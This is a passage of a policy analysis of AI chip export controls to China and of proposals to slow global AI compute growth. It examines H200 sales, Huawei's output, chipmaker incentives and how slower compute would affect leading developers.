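Supporters expect the sales to bring in revenue, keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business away from Chinese chipmakers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a bureau press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". President Trump cited jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had long argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)).

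#### Revenue for research

Selling 700,000 H200s from unsold stock at $27,000 each would have brought Nvidia about $19 billion. At its usual rate of spending, about $2 billion of that would go to research. But if the H200s are newly made and memory is scarce, Nvidia would earn about as much from using the same memory to make B200s instead. It would earn $2.7 billion from 100,000 H200s, compared with about $2.8 billion from 75,000 B200s at $37,000 each.

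Nvidia's comments in November 2026 fit this calculation. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that new limits on foreign data centres serving Chinese customers would not reduce Nvidia's total revenue, because so many other customers were waiting for chips (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)).

#### Dependence on American software

Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and have to rewrite and retune them to use Huawei's chips. Supporters of sales want Chinese developers to keep having to do this work if they switch. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting off American chips pushes China to build its own more effectively. Tech Policy Press reports that Chinese companies increasingly design their products for Chinese chips.

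The controls probably sped up this work, since a company that can't rely on foreign chips has a strong reason to support local ones. But it's hard to say by how much, because the Chinese government wanted its own chip industry anyway. In July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prioritise Chinese chips for inference. This would keep researchers on CUDA while reserving much of the inference market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

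Chinese companies still want Nvidia's hardware. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, or over $110,000 per chip, about three times the price a year earlier (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). American sales can prolong Chinese companies' dependence on Nvidia only if the Chinese government lets the chips in, and it limits imports because it fears that dependence.

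#### Less money for Chinese rivals

At the cap, Chinese companies would have spent about $24 billion on American chips, twice the $12 billion that Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in 2026, according to *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* (2026) in The Dossier, a partisan newsletter. But the sales would reduce Huawei's revenue only if it had chips it couldn't sell. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked memory. While supply is that short, Chinese buyers would buy the H200s as well as every chip Huawei can make.

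H200 sales would hurt Huawei more once it could produce enough chips to meet demand. By then the H200 would be an old design, so the United States would have to offer a newer chip to win the same customers. Holding Huawei back this way would therefore require selling China each new generation, which would let China's compute keep growing instead of rising once.

Some critics of the chip controls still support controls on chipmaking equipment. The technology policy institute ITIF (2025) argues that the chip bans hasten China's rise, but it praises the agreement with Japan and the Netherlands to withhold the most advanced machines. Equipment controls limit how many chips Huawei can make, however much money it has.

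### How much compute Chinese chipmakers produce

The argument that controls have already failed depends on Chinese chips being good enough and plentiful enough to replace Nvidia's. CFR compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and estimated their output. Its headline figures (5%, 4% and 2%) come from a scenario meant to be generous to Huawei.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, high scenario | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
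| Share of Nvidia's processing power | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Huawei chips, median scenario | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Share of Nvidia's processing power | under 3% | – | 1% |

Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025 in both scenarios, but its share falls because Nvidia also makes more chips and improves each one faster. The best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025, and CFR expects the ratio to reach 17 by late 2027. Huawei's planned 2026 chips have less processing power than the 910C they follow, and Huawei doesn't plan to release a chip that beats the H200 until the end of 2027.

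CFR's high scenario for 2025, in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips, now looks like a central one, because Epoch AI also estimates Huawei's output that year at about 800,000. The percentages also depend on how computing power is measured. CFR probably rated Nvidia's newest chip on 4-bit arithmetic, where it performs best. Measured in H100e, Huawei's 800,000 chips would provide about 6% of Nvidia's total computing power rather than 5%.

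These peak figures also overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100, although it has about 80% of the processing power on paper. Huawei may also be unable to sustain some of its output. TSMC made nearly 3 million dies for Huawei's chips in 2023 and 2024, before anyone discovered that the order came through a front company, and Huawei can't replace that stock from TSMC.

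There is less evidence for 2026. Huawei's expected revenue of $12 billion would be 60% more than in 2025, while the world's additions of AI compute have been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If Huawei's compute grew in line with its revenue and Nvidia's with the world's, Huawei's share would have fallen from 5% to about 3%. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* gives a lower figure. It estimates that planned production of 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips in a year would amount to less than 1% of the computing capacity that American competitors make.

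CFR notes that Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, hoped to sell 300,000 chips, equal to about 12% of Huawei's processing power in the high scenario. Including them barely changes the comparison with Nvidia, because including Google's chips would add about 34% to Nvidia's total. China's factories were therefore far from making American chips unnecessary, which supports the case against sales. It also means China gave up a lot of compute when it refused the H200.

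### What happened to the H200s

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026. But that month, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that the chips weren't allowed into the country, and the government told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. On the day BIS posted the rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the H200. CFR had called China's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", but China kept resisting after the United States offered the better H200.

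American approvals came faster than deliveries. In July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Li reported that the number of licensed buyers was growing at the same time (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). The United States eventually approved at least ten Chinese companies, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent alone could reportedly buy more than 400,000 chips.

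*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200 deliveries in August. Each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Nvidia's results support the report that deliveries had begun, showing $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips and systems to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $27,000 each, this would be about 89,000 H200s, but the actual number may be smaller because the sales total can include servers and other Hopper products.

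Chinese companies had few places to put chips that couldn't enter the mainland. The BIS rule still presumed that licenses for their sites in other countries would be refused, but Hong Kong was an option because US export rules treat it as part of China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which couldn't supply enough power to run them. In November, two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there. Those chips would draw 420 megawatts at full power, not counting servers and cooling.

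That number is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth about $16 billion, almost seven times Nvidia's reported sales for the quarter. They also can't have arrived much earlier, because Kessler said in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia may not have recorded most of the chips as sales, or may have recorded them as sales to another country. The count could also be wrong.

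If it is right, the policy temporarily reduced the compute in use worldwide. The stored chips equal about a third of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. They could have earned about $24 billion a year at September's rents if they had been installed in data centres with power.

On 17 November Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and expected no such sales in its next quarter (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). She didn't explain why, but she later told CNBC that Nvidia no longer shipped the H200 anywhere, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*. So Nvidia may have stopped because the H200 had reached the end of its life. By then it was two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin chips (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite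 US approval*).

### Why the cap was a poor forecast

Several limits apply to the number of chips that can reach Chinese data centres, and the smallest sets the maximum. The US cap turned out to be one of the largest, so it didn't set that maximum.

| Limit or quantity | H200s |
|---|---|
| CFR's scenario for 2026 | 3 million |
| Chinese orders by January | over 2 million |
| US cap, including AMD's equivalent | about 890,000 |
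| In storage in Hong Kong, November | about 600,000 |
| US approvals for three large buyers | over 400,000 |
| Expected Chinese approvals, as of July | under 200,000 |
| Nvidia's sales in the quarter to 25 October | about 89,000 |
| Known deliveries to the mainland | about 10,000 each to several companies |

The 89,000 chips would add about 5% to China's compute, while sales at the cap would add 47%. The 5% figure probably overstates the increase from chips in use by November, because some of the chips sold may be among those in Hong Kong.

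IAPS, CNAS and IFP were estimating how much the rule could allow, so the cap was the right number to use. A government deciding whether to permit sales should consider the most a buyer might take, especially when it can't get the chips back. CNAS also described China's resistance in January. The 890,000 figure shouldn't be used to predict sales, though, and the low sales don't show that the rule itself was strict.

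Estimates based on a cap for one chip also leave out the other chips that buyers can order. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. Their combined list price is over $35 billion. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a licence, so each card can provide at most about 0.3 H100e. Three million cards could therefore provide up to 900,000 H100e, about as much as the whole H200 cap, though they are less suited to training large models. These are orders rather than deliveries, and the Chinese government could block them too.

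China could also reverse its decision and let the H200s into the mainland. If there really are 600,000 of them in Hong Kong, this would raise China's compute by almost a third, even if Nvidia shipped no more chips.

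## Whether competition would undo a deliberate slowdown

A chipmaker that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals, and it could probably delay the growth of AI compute by about a year at most. Competition would do much less to undermine a limit on all chipmakers at once, because the main ones all depend on the same few suppliers.

### Proposals to slow the supply of chips

Most people who want to slow the supply of AI chips think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want more time to prevent one. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, makes the most far-reaching proposal. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, he calls for an international agreement to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would compensate the companies and pay people who handed in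 chips. In August 2026 he told Democracy Now! that the basic task was to stop building AI chips and data centres and take some existing chips offline.

In *We need a hardware moratorium now*, Knaan Harpaz (2026) proposes halting the production and sale of new AI chips for training, but letting owners keep using the chips they have. He accepts that this would cost trillions of dollars. Another LessWrong post, *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, considers cutting production by 95% for a few years, or keeping chips at their current speed. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2022) lists several ways to reduce the compute available for AI, including rules on production and trade, choices by sellers, and buying up compute. Others have suggested taxing AI chips.

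The table shows what these measures would do if every maker and country followed them, assuming that additions would otherwise grow 2.5-fold each year.

| Measure | Yearly additions of compute | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| Release the next generation a year late | A third lower than planned | About 5 months behind |
| Stop improving chips | Grow 1.7 times a year | Falls further behind each year |
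| Tax chips at 100% of their price | Half as large | About 9 months behind |
| Cut production by 95% | A twentieth of the current level | Stock almost stops growing |
| Halt production and remove chips | None | Stock shrinks |

The tax estimate assumes that buyers spend the same total as they would without the tax, so doubling the price halves the number of chips they can buy. After that drop, additions would still grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. To lower the growth rate, governments would have to keep raising the tax. If the tax raised chip prices by another 20% every year, additions would grow by a factor of about 2.1 a year (2.5 ÷ 1.2).

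In a shortage, a chip tax might not reduce sales. If customers will pay $37,000 for every B200 that Nvidia can make, Nvidia could pay a $10,000 tax on each one out of its profit and still sell them all. The tax would move money from Nvidia to the government, although lower profits might discourage chipmakers from expanding later. A tax in only one country would mostly send the chips to other countries.

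### What a chipmaker gains by acting alone

The usual objection to a voluntary slowdown is that someone will break it. A LessWrong commenter wrote in reply to the proposal to stop making GPUs that "any company defecting from the heroic sacrifice would massively benefit".

An example with invented numbers shows why. Two chipmakers share a market worth $100 billion a year in profit before development costs. Each can spend $10 billion developing a better chip to release this year, or wait and keep selling the old one. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one releases a better chip, it wins 80% of the market. The table shows each firm's profit in billions of dollars.

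| | Firm B releases | Firm B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A releases** | A 40, B 40 | A 70, B 20 |
| **Firm A waits** | A 20, B 70 | A 50, B 50 |

Firm A earns $20 billion more by releasing its chip than by waiting, whatever Firm B does. The same is true for B, so both release their chips, although each would earn $10 billion more if both waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The effect on compute depends just as much on whether both firms wait. Suppose the better chip gives 49% more processing power per dollar and buyers' total spending stays the same. If both firms wait to release it, buyers get a third less new compute than if both release it. If only A waits, they get 7% less, because most of them switch to B.

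#### A binding rule

A fine of more than $20 billion for an early release would make waiting the better choice for both firms. Suppose the fine were $30 billion. If B released its chip early, A would earn $10 billion by doing the same and $20 billion by waiting. If B waited, A would earn $40 billion by releasing early and $50 billion by waiting. Paying each firm more than $20 billion to wait would work equally well, and Krueger's proposal to compensate companies can be understood this way.

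#### Rivals that can't expand

The objection assumes that B can make enough chips to serve A's customers. If B can increase its output by only a tenth, A keeps 45% of the market even when it waits alone.

| A's profit (billion dollars) | A releases | A waits |
|---|---|---|
| B releases | 40 | 45 |
| B waits | 45 | 50 |

Waiting is now better for A in both cases, because releasing a new chip costs $10 billion and wins few customers. This assumes the new chip earns no more per sale than the old one. If it earned over 10% more, A would do better to release it. A shortage therefore protects a slow firm from losing customers, but it doesn't remove the firm's reason to upgrade.

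#### Shared suppliers

If both firms buy from the same suppliers, the effect depends on how A slows down. If A delays a new design but keeps making the old chip, it still uses its share of the memory and packaging, so B can't easily replace the lost compute. If A makes fewer chips, B can buy the memory and packaging that A no longer uses, and world output may hardly fall.

A government could also apply the limit to suppliers. If the only suitable foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) couldn't accept new designs from anyone, neither firm could release a better chip.

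### How fast rivals can expand

Nvidia supplies over 60% of the processing power of AI chips, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). If only Nvidia released its next generation a year late, its chips would provide a third less compute than planned, and the compute added worldwide would be about 20% lower until rivals filled the gap. Assuming additions kept growing 2.5 times a year, chip makers sold roughly 10 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, so the gap would be about 2 million H100e a quarter.

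Google's chips are the most obvious replacement. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026, which added about 1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000. The rest of the increase came from a switch to more powerful chips. Two more increases of about 1 million H100e, on top of what Broadcom already planned, would fill the gap that Nvidia left.

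Broadcom expects to keep growing quickly. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, more than three times as much as a year earlier, and that the company expected $21.7 billion in the next. In Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says shipments of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta are also increasing. Amazon and AMD are expanding too. Microsoft also makes its own chips, but Epoch AI notes that Microsoft and Meta produce far fewer than Google and Amazon.

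Customers are ready to switch suppliers. Google once kept its TPUs for itself and its cloud customers, but now sells whole systems to other companies. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic alone wanted at least a million TPUs. It also argues that buyers benefit from TPUs before using any, presumably because having an alternative lets them bargain harder with Nvidia.

But Broadcom grew by using parts it had arranged in advance, so its growth doesn't show that it could replace Nvidia's chips at short notice. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how Nvidia and its main rivals share TSMC's processor and packaging lines. In 2025 Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of both advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI. Buying everything that went to other customers would have increased their combined supply by at most about 11%.

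Processor supply limited production much less. The four companies used only about 12% of the advanced processor dies made in 2025, so TSMC could have made more for AI if phone and computer makers had taken fewer. Epoch AI finds that packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and memory limited it through 2025. It also estimates that memory's share of the four companies' spending on chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025.

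If Nvidia delayed a new design but kept making its old chips, rivals would therefore struggle to replace the lost compute. They could replace it much faster if Nvidia cut production, because they could buy the memory and packaging it no longer needed. They would still need time to order processors, test systems and help customers move their software, so the world would probably lose some compute for several quarters.

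### Why a monopolist would still upgrade

Nvidia might keep improving its chips even if it had no rivals, because its new chips would still compete with those it has already sold. A customer who owns a working chip will replace it only if the new one is enough of an improvement.

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) estimated the strength of this effect in processors for personal computers. Intel and AMD sold about 95% of these processors. AMD never left the market, so Goettler and Gordon couldn't observe what Intel would do without it. Instead, they fitted a model of the market to real data and then removed AMD from the model.

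The model works in three-month periods. Each firm sells one processor, sets its price and chooses how much to spend on research. Spending more raises the chance that the firm's processor will be 20% faster in the next period. A firm that has fallen behind can improve more easily, because it can learn from the leader. Consumers compare the processors on sale with the one they own, and decide whether to buy now or wait for something better or cheaper. Each sale reduces the firm's later demand, because people who have just upgraded are unlikely to do so again soon.

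Goettler and Gordon used data from 1993 to 2004 on the two firms' prices, costs, sales, research spending and processor speeds, and surveys of the computers people owned. They estimated how much consumers cared about price, speed and brand, and how efficiently each firm turned research into better processors. They chose the values that made the simulated market most similar to the real one on 15 measures, such as average prices and how often each firm improved its best processor. The fit was reasonable but imperfect. For example, Intel's average price was $206 in the model and $220 in the data.

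They then simulated the market with AMD, without it, and with a rival as strong as Intel.

| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone | Intel and an equal rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | $194 | $297 | $147 |
| Chance that the best processor improves by 20% in a quarter | 59.9% | 62.4% | 50.1% |
| Improvement per year at that rate | 55% | 58% | 44% |
| Research spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million | $652 million |
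| Consumers' total benefit, after what they pay | $2,978 billion | $2,857 billion | $3,012 billion |

Intel would have innovated about 4% faster without AMD. It could have charged much more for each upgrade, which would have made research more profitable, and it would still have had to persuade people to replace processors that hardly wear out. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases were replacements. A rival equal to Intel would have slowed innovation, because price competition would have reduced the profit from a better processor.

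Consumers would still have been about $12 billion a year worse off without AMD. After five years, Intel's best processor would have been about 10% faster, but the average price would have been 53% higher. At these rates, faster innovation would take more than 20 years to make up for the higher price. A monopoly could therefore improve its chips faster and still slow the growth of compute for a long time, because buyers could afford fewer chips.

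The result depends on how quickly new buyers arrive and how firms set prices. In the model, new consumers equal to 2.6% of the market arrive each quarter, or about 11% a year. Goettler and Gordon found that if first-time buyers arrived fast enough, two competing firms would innovate faster than a monopolist, who could sell to those buyers without persuading anyone to upgrade. The result also reverses if firms set prices without considering how today's sales reduce later demand.

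The AI chip market has been growing far faster than the market Goettler and Gordon studied. Old chips make up so little of the stock that nearly all purchases add to owners' compute rather than replace worn-out or outdated chips. By Goettler and Gordon's reasoning, competition probably makes AI chips improve faster today, and a chipmaker without rivals would have less reason to improve its chips quickly.

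The model also has no limit on how many processors a firm can make. When memory is scarce, Nvidia can sell every chip without persuading anyone to upgrade, and rivals can't win many of its customers with lower prices. A better design is then worth developing mainly if Nvidia earns more from each scarce part. For memory, that gain can be tiny, since Nvidia earns only about 3% more per memory stack from a B200 than from an H200. But customers short of electricity have a stronger reason to pay for the newer chip.

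Goettler and Gordon's finding would become more relevant if AI chip sales levelled off. Most sales would then eventually be replacements, as they were for personal computers, and Nvidia would need better chips to keep selling even without rivals.

### Why buyers keep buying

The companies that buy AI chips face a problem similar to the chipmakers'. Suppose two AI companies compete for $150 billion of revenue a year, and each earns a share in proportion to its compute. Each company spends either $40 billion or $20 billion on compute.

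| Spending on compute | Profit of the first company | Profit of the second company |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion each | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $40 billion and $20 billion | $60 billion | $30 billion |
| $20 billion each | $55 billion | $55 billion |

Both companies would earn $20 billion more if both spent less. But a company that cut its spending alone would lose $5 billion, and if both had cut back, either could gain $5 billion by raising its spending again. Hyperscalers have the same incentive when they compete to rent out chips, because a customer who can't get capacity from one will try another.

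The example exaggerates the conflict by fixing total revenue. In a shortage, a company that buys more chips can serve new customers as well as take customers from rivals. So some buyers may not want to spend less, even if everyone else agreed to. Companies worried about safety have a different reason to want joint restraint. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in research published in June that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace AI development.

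Anthropic has nevertheless kept adding capacity. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* describes Anthropic's agreement to use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, its largest commitment at the time. Orders like this help suppliers plan new production, but they make it expensive for the buyer to back out.

Contracts make slowing down less attractive, whether a company does it alone or together with its competitor. In the example above, suppose each company has already committed $30 billion of its $40 billion. Halving its compute then saves only $10 billion. If one company cuts back alone, its profit falls from $35 billion to $20 billion, a loss three times as large as it would have been without the commitment. If both cut back, each gains $10 billion rather than $20 billion.

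Debt has the same effect. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone on more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. In June, the three companies completed the first $35 billion of financing, which is for one gigawatt of Anthropic's capacity. If that $35 billion were all a five-year loan at 8% interest, the repayments would be almost $9 billion a year, whether or not the chips were running.

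These commitments eventually expire, and a buyer may be able to rent out its unused capacity, although that only transfers the compute to another user. A government could also limit new orders while letting companies complete existing ones. The slowdown would then start a year or more after the rule, but fewer companies would face losses on contracts they had signed before it.

### Joint limits and partial slowdowns

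Few industries would be as easy to limit jointly as AI chipmaking. Krueger points out that TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which uses lenses from the German company Zeiss. Inspectors could watch these suppliers and the few memory makers instead of thousands of AI developers.

New competitors couldn't quickly get around such a limit. Knaan Harpaz puts the cost of an advanced chip factory at more than $20 billion and argues that nobody could hide one. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published online alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need over a decade to reproduce the whole supply chain. China has a head start because Huawei has a separate supply chain.

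Concentration among suppliers makes a limit easier to enforce, but governments would still have to want one. Competition law generally forbids companies from agreeing to hold back products, so the state would have to impose the limit. The United States and its allies control most of the important suppliers, but Krueger considers the United States the main obstacle because it is racing so hard to build more powerful AI. Compensation for lost sales would also be expensive, at almost $200 billion for a single year at the 2025 level. Knaan Harpaz concedes that China might refuse to take part.

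Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back, including human cloning and nuclear energy, to answer the claim that restraint is hopeless. These cases show that commercial value doesn't make a technology inevitable. They are weaker evidence about chips, because laws and public disapproval restrained most of the companies and researchers at the same time, so none of them had to give up a market to a rival that was free to continue.

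She also argues that people tend to dismiss a delay as worthless if it can't last forever. Judging by the figures for Nvidia, a partial slowdown would have a small but real effect. If Nvidia alone released its next generation a year late and rivals couldn't expand beyond their existing plans, additions to the world's AI compute would be 20% lower, a delay of about three months. If rivals filled half the gap, the delay would be about six weeks.

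Even a much larger sacrifice by one company would have a limited effect. Suppose Nvidia stopped making AI chips, and the other makers, which supply 40% of the AI compute added each year, kept multiplying their additions by 2.5 annually. They would reach the whole industry's former level of additions after one year (0.4 × 2.5 = 1), so additions would stay a year behind their earlier path. The delay could be shorter if rivals took over Nvidia's supply of memory and packaging, or longer if they struggled to turn that supply into working systems. *Stop AI now* makes the same objection to a pause by one country, predicting that others would catch up within a few months or years.

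## What slower compute growth would do to AI development

Slower growth in the world's compute would probably affect the leading AI developers late, because they used less than half of the total at the end of 2025 and can still take more from other users. Their models would then improve more slowly, but estimates of the delay range from about a year to almost a decade. Customers would notice the slowdown sooner, through higher prices and limits on use.

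### From world compute to one model

The compute in a training run depends on how many chips are operating worldwide, what share the developer has, what fraction of that share goes to the run, how fast the chips do useful work and how long the run lasts.

OpenAI had about 1.7 million of the 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute that year about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D). R&D includes the final run that produces a model and the experiments that test ideas beforehand. In 2024, most of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in one calculation that final runs take a tenth of R&D compute. If so, about 5% of OpenAI's compute, or 85,000 H100e, was training final models at any one time. Running for 90 days at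 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, those chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. At least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

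The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the world's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The difference must have come from other factors, such as the share of the world's chips that one developer holds and the share of its chips that it uses for a single run. Most of these factors have a limit, and neither share can exceed 100%.

A developer whose compute stopped growing could still enlarge its final training runs for a while. Raising the share of its chips used for these runs from 5% to 50% would let them keep growing fourfold each year for about 20 months, but would leave no compute for experiments.

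Training runs could also get longer. A developer that has to finish by a fixed date and can't upgrade during the run gets more chips and better algorithms by starting later, but less time. If its compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, the best run length is about four and a half months. That rises to about six months if compute growth slows to twofold a year. The longer run uses about a third more compute, which is a one-time gain.

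### How much compute the leading developers can still take

The table compares the five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates and the central figure of 16 million H100e in operation.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100e) | 90% interval | Share of operating compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 10% |
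| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 4% |

Together they used about 38% of the compute in operation. The share would be 51% if only 12 million H100e were in operation, the lower estimate, but Epoch AI thinks it is probably under half. The rest ran recommender systems, smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

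Epoch AI gives an example of how fast the leading developers could use up this room to grow. If the top two have 20% of total compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five.

If chip supply grew more slowly, the two developers' compute would reach the limit set by the world total sooner. In the next table, their compute grows fourfold a year from a 20% share, and the growth rate of the world total varies.

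| Growth of world total per year | Time until they use half | Time until they use all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.2 years | 5.6 years |
| 2.5× | 1.9 years | 3.4 years |
| 2× | 1.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.5× | 11 months | 1.6 years |
| 1× (no growth) | 8 months | 14 months |

Half is a more realistic limit than all, since Google and Meta are unlikely to give up the chips they need for their own models. Even so, if growth in the world's compute fell from 3x to 2x a year, the two developers could keep quadrupling their compute each year for more than a year before their growth also fell to 2x. Someone watching only the leading developers during that time might conclude that the slowdown had failed.

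Spending figures suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic are still increasing their share. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while hyperscalers' capital spending grows about 1.7-fold a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

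Compute can grow at a different rate from spending because chip prices change. If prices fell at their usual rate, quadrupling spending each year would buy five to six times as much compute as the year before. But chip rents rose in 2026, so part of the extra money went to higher prices.

Contracts would help the largest developers in a shortage. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* puts Anthropic's spending commitments at $895 billion, nearly seven times its cash and short-term investments. Epoch AI nevertheless argued in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' growth. Some contracts are less secure than others. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX's AI unit is worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. In a shortage, the supplier could threaten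 to end the agreement unless Anthropic paid more.

Once the leaders have no more share to gain, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. For their compute to keep quadrupling every year, the industry would have to multiply its spending by 2.7 to 3.1 annually, even with chips improving by 30% to 50% a year. Epoch AI expects spending to be near $1 trillion a year by then, and thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

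### Whether better algorithms can replace compute

A better algorithm lets a developer get the same result with fewer operations, so a developer short of chips has a strong reason to look for one. The usual example is V3, which DeepSeek trained on H800s. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of the compute used to train GPT-4, yet V3 did at least as well as the original GPT-4 on common tests.

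The saving is less remarkable given that V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. If algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, a developer at the end of 2024 should have needed about a ninth of GPT-4's compute to match it. DeepSeek therefore shows that a developer with few chips can keep up with the general improvement in algorithms, but not that scarcity makes algorithms improve faster. DeepSeek and developers with more chips can also copy each other's methods.

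The opposing argument is that researchers need compute to find better algorithms. They try many versions of an idea, most of which fail, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Studies of algorithmic progress often compare old and new algorithms on the same hardware and credit the whole difference to the algorithm. That comparison leaves out the experiments that led to the new algorithm, which might never have happened if chips had stayed as expensive.

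Most of these experiments are much smaller than the final run, so a rule that limited only the largest runs would not restrict them. But a general shortage of chips would make every experiment more expensive.

### What labs' hiring and spending suggest

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. Its measure is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company raises its compute per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. Extra researchers can largely make up for missing compute if the elasticity is above 1, but not if it is below 1. At zero, every experiment needs a fixed amount of each.

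The table shows what would happen if a company increased its research labour tenfold, for example with AI agents, but got no more compute. It assumes that labour and compute start out equally important.

| Elasticity | Research effort after a tenfold rise in labour |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× |
| 1 | 3.2× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× |
| 0 | 1× (no gain) |

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from accounts and job postings, and compute prices from cloud rents. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024.

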